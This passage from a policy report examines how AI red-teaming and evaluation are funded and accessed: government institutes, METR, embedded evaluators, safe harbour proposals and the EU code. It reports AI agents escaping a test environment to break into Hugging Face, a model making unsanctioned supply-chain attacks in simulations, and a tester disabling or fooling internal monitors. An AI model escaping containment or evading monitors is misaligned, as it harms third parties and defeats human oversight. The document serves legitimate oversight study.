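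CAISI, the US center that examined Fable 5's safeguards, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's.

| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
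| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10–11 million |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No figure |
| Agreements or partnerships | Major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Work with OpenAI in 2025 | Biological safeguards, from May | Security of ChatGPT agent, in July |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Interim director | Acting director |

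According to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), the center currently has $11 million in funding, and the administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill he sponsors that would establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

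A small team can still do valuable work. In July 2025 the center's specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. They first thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. Testers with less time might have recorded the flaws as harmless.

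The center has also gained access to more companies. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the new agreements cover testing before and after release, and that developers may supply models with weaker safeguards or none.

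More agreements have not led to more public results. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. But in October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the center.

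When that partnership began in February 2025, Scale AI argued that outside testers would save governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure. Scale sells such services, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The UK built its own, which is one reason its institute can attack a single company's safeguards for months.

### The case for state testers, and its limits

A government can pay red-teamers whether or not their findings please a developer. An outside company that needs repeat business may worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. The UK institute doesn't rely on developers for money, though it does rely on them for access. It also says it has long-term funding commitments, which let people work on an attack for months without a prize at the end.

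Governments have knowledge that private testers often lack, and Anthropic singles out governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence and threat analysis. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Staff with security clearance can in principle check a model's answers against secret information about weapons or known attackers, which a bounty programme could not show its participants.

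The US center has public funding, but its leadership has been unstable. According to AP, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since.

Political priorities can also affect what a state tester looks for. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security when he announced the center's new mission. The budget request for 2027 lists the center's testing work alongside the global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In September 2025 the center reported shortcomings and risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those findings may well be right, but a body that is supposed to help American models win customers has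 less reason to publish equally critical findings about them.

AP also reports that the administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to alter or tone down findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials will move there. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

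The UK institute also has conflicts of interest. Its parent department promotes the British AI industry, and the department's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to spend. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. People who have worked at AI companies know how those companies operate, which helps with testing, but they may find it harder to question assumptions they once shared.

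Voluntary access is probably the more serious limit. AP contrasts AI with cars, which US government researchers crash-test, publishing the results and setting national standards. The UK institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer supplies it, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the final check was complete. Governments have stronger powers, as the US export order on Fable 5 showed, but using them often could make developers less willing to volunteer their models.

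The institute also limits what it publishes. It sensibly withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. But its trends report also omits the names of the systems and developers it compares, which the institute says it does not aim to rank, so a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't find out which one took ten minutes to break and which took seven hours.

Elsewhere the institute does name models, even when the result is unwelcome to a company whose cooperation it needs. In September 2026, weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A tester that relied on OpenAI for income might have found that result harder to publish.

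## Paying for independent testing: METR and the embedded evaluators

Testers outside government also need an income, and the companies they examine have the most money to spend on their work. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) has tried to avoid depending on those companies by relying on donations. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, and it had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in early 2024. In October 2026 it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

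METR's work is much broader than red-teaming, so only part of its income counts as money for red-teaming. It also measures how long a task AI agents can finish without help, surveys workers about how much AI speeds them up, and reviews the risk reports that companies write about their own models. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation.

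### Donations, commitments and free tokens

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. If METR had 50 staff and each cost $500,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads, $71 million would last just under three years.

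The assumed cost per person is high because METR recruits from the same small group of researchers as the AI companies. Barnes wrote in an undated post that hiring was METR's main constraint, and that fundraising limited it because the companies' pay was rising so fast.

Earlier funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for a joint programme with the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, of which about $17 million was for METR. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street as supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

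METR takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It seems to have tightened the rule on employees. Barnes wrote in the post that METR was open to gifts from them, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and bill model use. It describes the amount as significant but gives no dollar value. At the prices given three sections earlier, running GPT-6 Astra once through 77 long tasks costs more than $30,000, so free use of a model can be worth a lot to a small organisation.

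NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that receiving free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Refusing cash therefore removes only one of the reasons to go easy on a company, though none of this is evidence that METR has softened a finding.

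### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to examine the incident. CNBC reports that METR assigned two employees and a contractor and took no payment from OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the contractor as a researcher from another AI safety non-profit. The team first spent two days on site, and OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days.

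Three people working eight-hour days for six days work 144 person-hours in total, worth $14,400 at the specialist rate of $100 an hour used earlier. The team surely did more work elsewhere, but its time on site was very short for the size of the incident. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion, so the team could have spent about 30 seconds on each in 144 person-hours.

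The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. With more money, the investigators could have hired more people to read, but only OpenAI could have given them more days on site.

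Two other METR jobs fit the definition of red-teaming better. Both tested internal monitoring systems, which are meant to catch a company's own AI agents misbehaving. METR's *Updates* lists a test of Anthropic's system, published in March 2026, on which one staff member spent three weeks. In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI's system, on which one METR employee and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks. At 40 hours a week, the two jobs took about 120 and 240 person-hours, a small fraction of the estimated 4,720 hours in Anthropic's two-month bounty.

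Both tests found new vulnerabilities. At Anthropic, the tester played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the tester almost immediately if they had also had access to the tester's notes and brainstorming, as they do to a model's written reasoning. It concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. An outsider with only a public chatbot could not have run this test, but with access from Anthropic, one person got useful results in three weeks.

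METR can choose its research questions, but it depends on companies for most of what it assesses. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 as partnerships with companies. The three without company involvement cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released many of their models for anyone to download.

Companies may also see the results first. Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before it was published in September 2026, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR disclosed this arrangement and did the evaluation without pay. It also said that the summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not whether the model followed its intended goals.

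### Grants, gifts and investors

Few outside testers can raise money on METR's scale. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable giving by entrepreneurs, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI is developing the tests for a group that supports the EU AI Office. In an earlier test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has a reason to choose a success story, because it is advertising its grants to donors.

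It also describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force on manipulation. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 2,000 hours, or almost two specialists working full-time for the six months, with nothing left for computing. A grant like this can produce a good set of tests, but running them on models released after the grant ends requires new funding.

General support provides more continuity because the recipient can move the money between projects. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million of general support in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and a separate $600,000 for computing in July. This shows how much a donor will give an organisation it trusts, but it is not a red-teaming budget, because Epoch AI mostly measures AI progress and runs benchmarks.

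Developers also give money away. Microsoft's gifts to 18 university laboratories are unrestricted, so the laboratories can spend them on things other than testing. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from several developers and philanthropists. Because the fund pools their money, a researcher whose results embarrass one developer doesn't depend on that developer alone for the next grant.

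Commercial evaluators can raise money from investors as well as charge fees. Vals AI builds benchmarks of how models perform on industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Its investors will expect it to find paying customers, and AI developers are obvious candidates.

| From | To | Amount | Date or duration | What it covers |
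|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audacious Project | METR | about $17 million | announced October 2024 | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Founders Pledge | FAR.AI | $500,000 | no figure | Tests for manipulation |
| Founders Pledge | Apart Research | $200,000 | six months | Tests for manipulation |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million | October 2026 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $600,000 | July 2026 | Computing |
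| UK AI Security Institute | Outside researchers | more than £15 million | no figure | Research grants |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | Outside researchers | more than $10 million at its start | from 2023 | Research grants |
| Investors | Vals AI | $40 million | August 2026 | Growth of the company |

The fees developers pay testing companies rarely become public, so the table leaves out what may be a large share of the market.

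University groups can compete for the research grants, but the grants pay for few tests of AI agents. The $200,000 that Apart Research received would pay for about six passes through the 77 long tasks with GPT-6 Astra, with nothing left for salaries. Attacks on ordinary chatbots are much cheaper, so a university can afford many of them.

Anyone who wants to see unreleased models must also pay for security. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit, and that others probed its systems for weaknesses in May. METR then spent more on security. It also has an outside certification of its security controls, which a small academic group would struggle to obtain. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, warned that outside evaluators already had trouble getting access and that rising security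 requirements would make it harder.

Universities are mostly left with work on public models and on methods, which can still be valuable. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon showed how little companies had disclosed about their early red-teaming, and they needed no secret access to do it.

### One fault, several customers

When a few specialised companies do much of the outside testing, a mistake at one of them can affect several developers. This happened in 2026 with Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations of AI models. OpenAI disclosed that one of Irregular's test environments, which was supposed to be isolated, could reach the public internet. The test's invented target name matched a real website, and the model attacked that site as if it were part of the exercise.

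Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity runs and found three cases, or about one in 47,000 runs, in which models had reached real systems from third-party test environments. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all stemmed from one fault in one evaluation scenario. Irregular fixed the fault and notified those affected.

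In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Bringing all testing back in-house would therefore not have prevented every accident of this kind.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. Such a halt also stops testers whose own systems are sound, and their grant or contract may run out while they wait. They can't make up the time by spending more, because the developer decides when testing resumes. Their findings may then arrive after a model's release, when they are more expensive to act on.

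The SC Media commentary proposes changes to testing contracts that would limit the damage from a faulty test environment. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the environment's version and network settings. If it found a serious fault while working for one customer, it would have to tell every customer whose runs had used the same environment. Customers could also ask which of their past runs the fault had affected. With these records, a developer might need to stop only the affected tests.

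### Accenture moves into Anthropic

Even without accidents, outside testers often have very little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the biology non-profit that tested GPT-6 Astra, five business days with the model before release. According to NPR, SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. If SecureBio had used five people at $100 an hour, another 16 days would have cost $64,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, so the release schedule probably limited the testing much more than the cost did.

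An embedded evaluator would avoid some of this rush. This is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and who can follow a model through training instead of first seeing it shortly before launch. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring in such evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise, including what he called "employee-like access".

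In the middle of that month, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Tom's Guide reports that the evaluators should be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Even a tenth of Anthropic's investment would provide $20 million a year for outside evaluation, well above the total contributions METR received in 2024.

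Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic said it did so because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, it said, the money should come from pooled or government sources. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits about pilots that the non-profits would fund themselves.

The bigger objection is that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to companies, through a joint business group that is part of a partnership dating from December 2025. A damaging report on Claude from Faculty could hurt sales that another part of Accenture is trying to make. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

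The letter's argument holds even though its signatories may want these contracts. Any evaluator that needs repeat business has some reason to avoid a harsh report, and one that earns much more by selling the company's products has more to lose.

On the other hand, very few organisations could supply a team for five years at short notice, and a large consulting firm can survive the loss of one client. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Banning every connection might leave nobody qualified. But a joint sales business is easier to avoid than a former colleague, and a client could reasonably insist that there be none.

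### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees, who can tell them which records to ask for. In October 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees the week before. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

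Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to him or to third parties. OpenAI disputed that description. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee may break a confidentiality rule to tell an evaluator something important. Without knowing what the employees shared and what the policy allowed, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, staff who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, unless the company gives them clear written permission.

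### OpenAI's four assessors

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had already named four areas and seven principles for outside assessment in September, including time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers, but it could also let a company release a model before the public learns what the assessors found, so the length matters.

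On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mother Jones sets out limits on their access.

| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
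| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and fix faults | Described only as "deep access"; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

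Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend, and reinforcement learning is training by reward. Some of these tasks overlap with red-teaming, but checking training data or reading a company's test results is closer to auditing. Goodfire is partly a supplier, since it will help OpenAI debug the models, but it also plans to publish what it finds.

OpenAI says that, depending on the task, assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the people responsible. The four organisations that attacked Astra from outside appear to have had much less access. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

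Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

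That rule is especially awkward after the dismissals. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a problem can't easily tell Apollo without the company learning of it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. It also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and said it expected to deepen these relationships.

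Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI itself linked the pilot to the voluntary accord it had signed at the White House, which called for an independent evaluator but did not promise employee-level access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues more harshly that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of the investigation's scope.

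Apollo's four months will end in mid-March 2027 if they began with the announcement. The best evidence so far of what inside access can achieve therefore comes from shorter projects before the pilot, such as the three-week tests of monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, in October and November. It needed Anthropic's co-operation for those reviews but did not have to wait for the new programmes.

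### Developer, donor, levy or state

Who funds a tester affects its independence, access to models and ability to keep working. No current funding arrangement does well on all three.

| Who pays | Independence | Access | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as with Accenture | Weak: the client can end the contract | Potentially very good, on the client's terms | Good while the client is willing |
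| Donors, as with METR | Good on money, less so on free tokens and access | By invitation | Depends on fundraising |
| A pooled levy on developers | Good if the developers don't choose the testers | Needs a separate rule | Good if payment is compulsory |
| The state, as with the UK institute | Good towards companies, less so towards ministers | Voluntary unless a law requires it | Depends on budgets and politics |

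Payment by the developer is the quickest to arrange, and a company is more likely to prepare special systems for a tester it has hired. This can work if the contract protects the tester's right to publish and the fee doesn't depend on the result, but the company still decides whether to hire the tester again. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue may start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Fathom promotes government-licensed evaluators, so Freedman has an interest in making this argument, but the incentive he describes is real.

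Evaluators funded by donations don't need to charge a fee, but they depend on their donors. A foundation may lose interest in AI or prefer tests of the risks it already worries about. METR's long list of donors protects it better than a single large gift would, but a small group with one six-month grant has no such protection. Donors also can't require a company to give evaluators access, and most of METR's assessments needed a company's agreement.

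With a levy, every large developer would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose the testers. The sums need not be large. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had split METR's $71 million equally, each would have paid just under $12 million. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $200 million a year on AI safety under its plan with Accenture. The fund could also pay for continuous testing of models already on sale, which developers have less reason to buy after launch.

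The difficulty is deciding who would control the fund. If the contributing companies appointed its board, they could together favour lenient evaluators, and an evaluator that criticised one company might lose funding from all of them. If payment were voluntary, as with the Frontier Model Forum's fund, a company could stop contributing after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would need a law, which would also have to set when testers could have access to a model and for how long.

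The state pays for the UK institute's long campaigns, and is probably the best source of money for work that involves secret information. The changes of leadership at the US center show how quickly political decisions can disrupt state funding. A government can also support private testers without employing them, as the UK institute does when it funds METR. This spreads the political risk and gives a non-profit another source of income that isn't a developer.

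A levy or a mix of state and philanthropic money looks better for independence than fees from the company under test. But a different source of money would not have given SecureBio more days with Astra, and it would not let Apollo interview anyone OpenAI had left off its list. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements for outside evaluation would change this.

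## Rules on access and resources: the safe harbour proposal and the EU code

Apollo, METR and the UK institute test models under agreements with the companies that build them. Most people who could look for flaws have no such agreement and use ordinary customer accounts, whose terms of service forbid much of a red-teamer's work.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers and collected the experiences of people who test AI models. The terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaks. A company could sue anyone who broke the terms or close their account without giving a reason. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to offer an appeal.

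Losing an account can do lasting damage, because researchers often need it for other projects. An artist found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withhold most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were reasonable.

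Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses the technical protection on copyrighted material. It isn't clear that a jailbreak violates either law, but few graduate students would want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Security researchers have already faced legal threats under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. OpenAI has also argued in court that the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had hacked ChatGPT to build its case.

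Researchers told Longpre and co-authors that they wait for others to go first, choose milder attacks than they would like, or share results only with people they know. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. It may understate the problem because it leaves out people who were too worried to start, and it doesn't measure how many tests never took place.

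### What the safe harbour would protect

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues ask developers for a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's policy for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts. It would also let them appeal a suspension, and would restore access if the suspension was a mistake.

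The researcher would also have duties, including testing only the systems the policy covers, leaving other people's data alone, reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection.

In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide, at their "final and sole discretion", whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher could therefore follow every rule and still lose protection after embarrassing the company. Longpre and colleagues want good faith judged by a standard that researchers could use to defend themselves in court.

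Developers have a reasonable worry about the technical promise, because a company that sees 100 requests about nerve agents from one account can't easily tell whether a chemist or a criminal sent them. The company could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, while tracing their use of the model and holding the institution responsible for any misuse. This prevents interruptions but helps only people with the right connections. Or the company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. Anyone could appeal, but a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

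Neither promise would protect a tester from criminal law. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images for any purpose, so only a government could make that testing legal. A safe harbour would not pay for anyone's time or computing either.

### Partial adoption

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal before Longpre and colleagues published it. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. Other developers' safe harbours covered only conventional security flaws, such as those that allow unauthorised access to an account.

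By 2026 many developers had made a narrower promise through the European Union's code of practice. Its signatories agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. A company normally can't delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. But the promise is part of a scheme in which companies publish criteria and choose among applicants, so it gives little assurance to anyone who hasn't applied.

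Bug bounties also permit testing, but only for the flaws a company chooses to pay for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised reporting channels in 2026, so the voluntary promises had evidently not solved the problem.

### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

Even a researcher with permission to test a model may not know whom to tell about a flaw. At the 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind compared AI with penetration testing, which has settled rules about who should hear of a flaw and when. A flaw in a model that other companies use through an API affects every product they have built on it, and no rule determines whether the finder should contact the developer, those companies or both.

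Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a system called coordinated flaw disclosure at the same workshop. It would extend model cards so that researchers know what a model should do, check reports automatically where possible, and provide a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw. Its scope would change as people found new uses for a model.

In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way to send each report to every affected developer. The person reporting a flaw would record the system and its version, describe the flaw and name the policy it breaks. They would also estimate how severe and common the flaw is and whom it could harm.

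The cases in earlier sections suggest it would also be useful to record how many attempts the attack took and which safeguards were switched on. Without this information, a second company couldn't tell whether the flaw is as serious in its own model. In the Fable 5 dispute, a shared report would have let other developers try the Amazon technique on their own models early on, but it would not have settled how dangerous the result was. A shared channel would also need good security, because a database of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals.

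### Time, staff and computing in the EU code

Permission and better reporting help people who already have the resources to test models, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also covers those resources. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, and the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. The code's safety and security chapter covers four main dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

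The chapter treats red-teaming as one of several acceptable evaluation methods, but it requires companies to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example with jailbreaks. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify a release, the more thorough those tests must be. The table gives the wording on resources from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

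| Resource | Wording |
|---|---|
| Time | "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" |
| Staff | "adequate staffing" |
| Computing | "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs" |
| Engineering | "adequate engineering budgets and support" |
| Access | "adequate access to the model to conduct the model evaluations" |
| Outside testers | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" |

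Only the entry on time contains a number, which the code gives as an example. The glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". The code does list what access can include, such as a model's written reasoning, its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as internal teams, and a company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

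Giving evaluators 20 days would be a large improvement on some recent practice. OpenAI, which has signed the code, gave SecureBio four business days with GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that a company can sign without making 20 days the norm for every evaluator. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the code, because the figure isn't a fixed minimum and other testers may have had longer.

The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. An evaluator can apparently take a fee from the developer as long as it doesn't depend on the money. This part of the definition may favour big consultancies, because Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a ten-person testing company with one customer might not. The code also calls for suitable policies on conflicts of interest, and Accenture's joint sales business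 with Anthropic is easier to question under that requirement.

### Testing after release, and the exemptions

A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. For its most capable models, it must then send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Each update must be based on another full assessment, though the company can reuse earlier work that still applies. An update is due sooner if something seriously undermines the company's reasons for thinking the model safe, as a widely shared universal jailbreak could.

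Between these assessments, the company runs lighter tests and gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model on sale. The evaluators should also get a version with the fewest safeguards. The code is therefore one of the few rules that treat testing as an ongoing process. But a company can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. Frontier developers release models so often that the second exception could apply regularly.

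External evaluation has two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed. The new model must score no higher on simple tests of ability, create no materially different danger and have no known difference, including in its safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. The word "known" weakens this last condition, because a company that hasn't attacked the new safeguards may not know they are worse. FAR.AI's uneven findings on two versions of Grok show that an older model's results can't establish whether a newer model's safeguards are worse.

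The second exemption applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company could abuse this by offering terms nobody would accept, although it would have to explain to the AI Office why it found no one and allow for the extra uncertainty of going without an evaluator. Genuine shortages are also likely, because evaluators need specialist knowledge and secure systems. Smaller developers get simpler reporting requirements and can ask the AI Office for help.

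### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. These three companies can still have duties under the AI Act if they offer models in the EU, but would have to show compliance in another way.

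The safety chapter applies to few of the signatories. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years unless the Commission updates it.

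Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the AI Act, not the code itself, so its first disputes will probably be about whether a company's testing met the Act's general requirements.

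The industry resisted some of these provisions during drafting. One objection was that giving outsiders so much time, engineering help, computing and open access went well beyond normal practice, and that bug bounties and responsible disclosure should count as alternatives. Companies have a legitimate security concern, since a version of a model without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked. But a bounty usually tests how well the finished product resists outsiders, so it can't replace a test of what the model would do without its safeguards.

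### Illinois requires an audit

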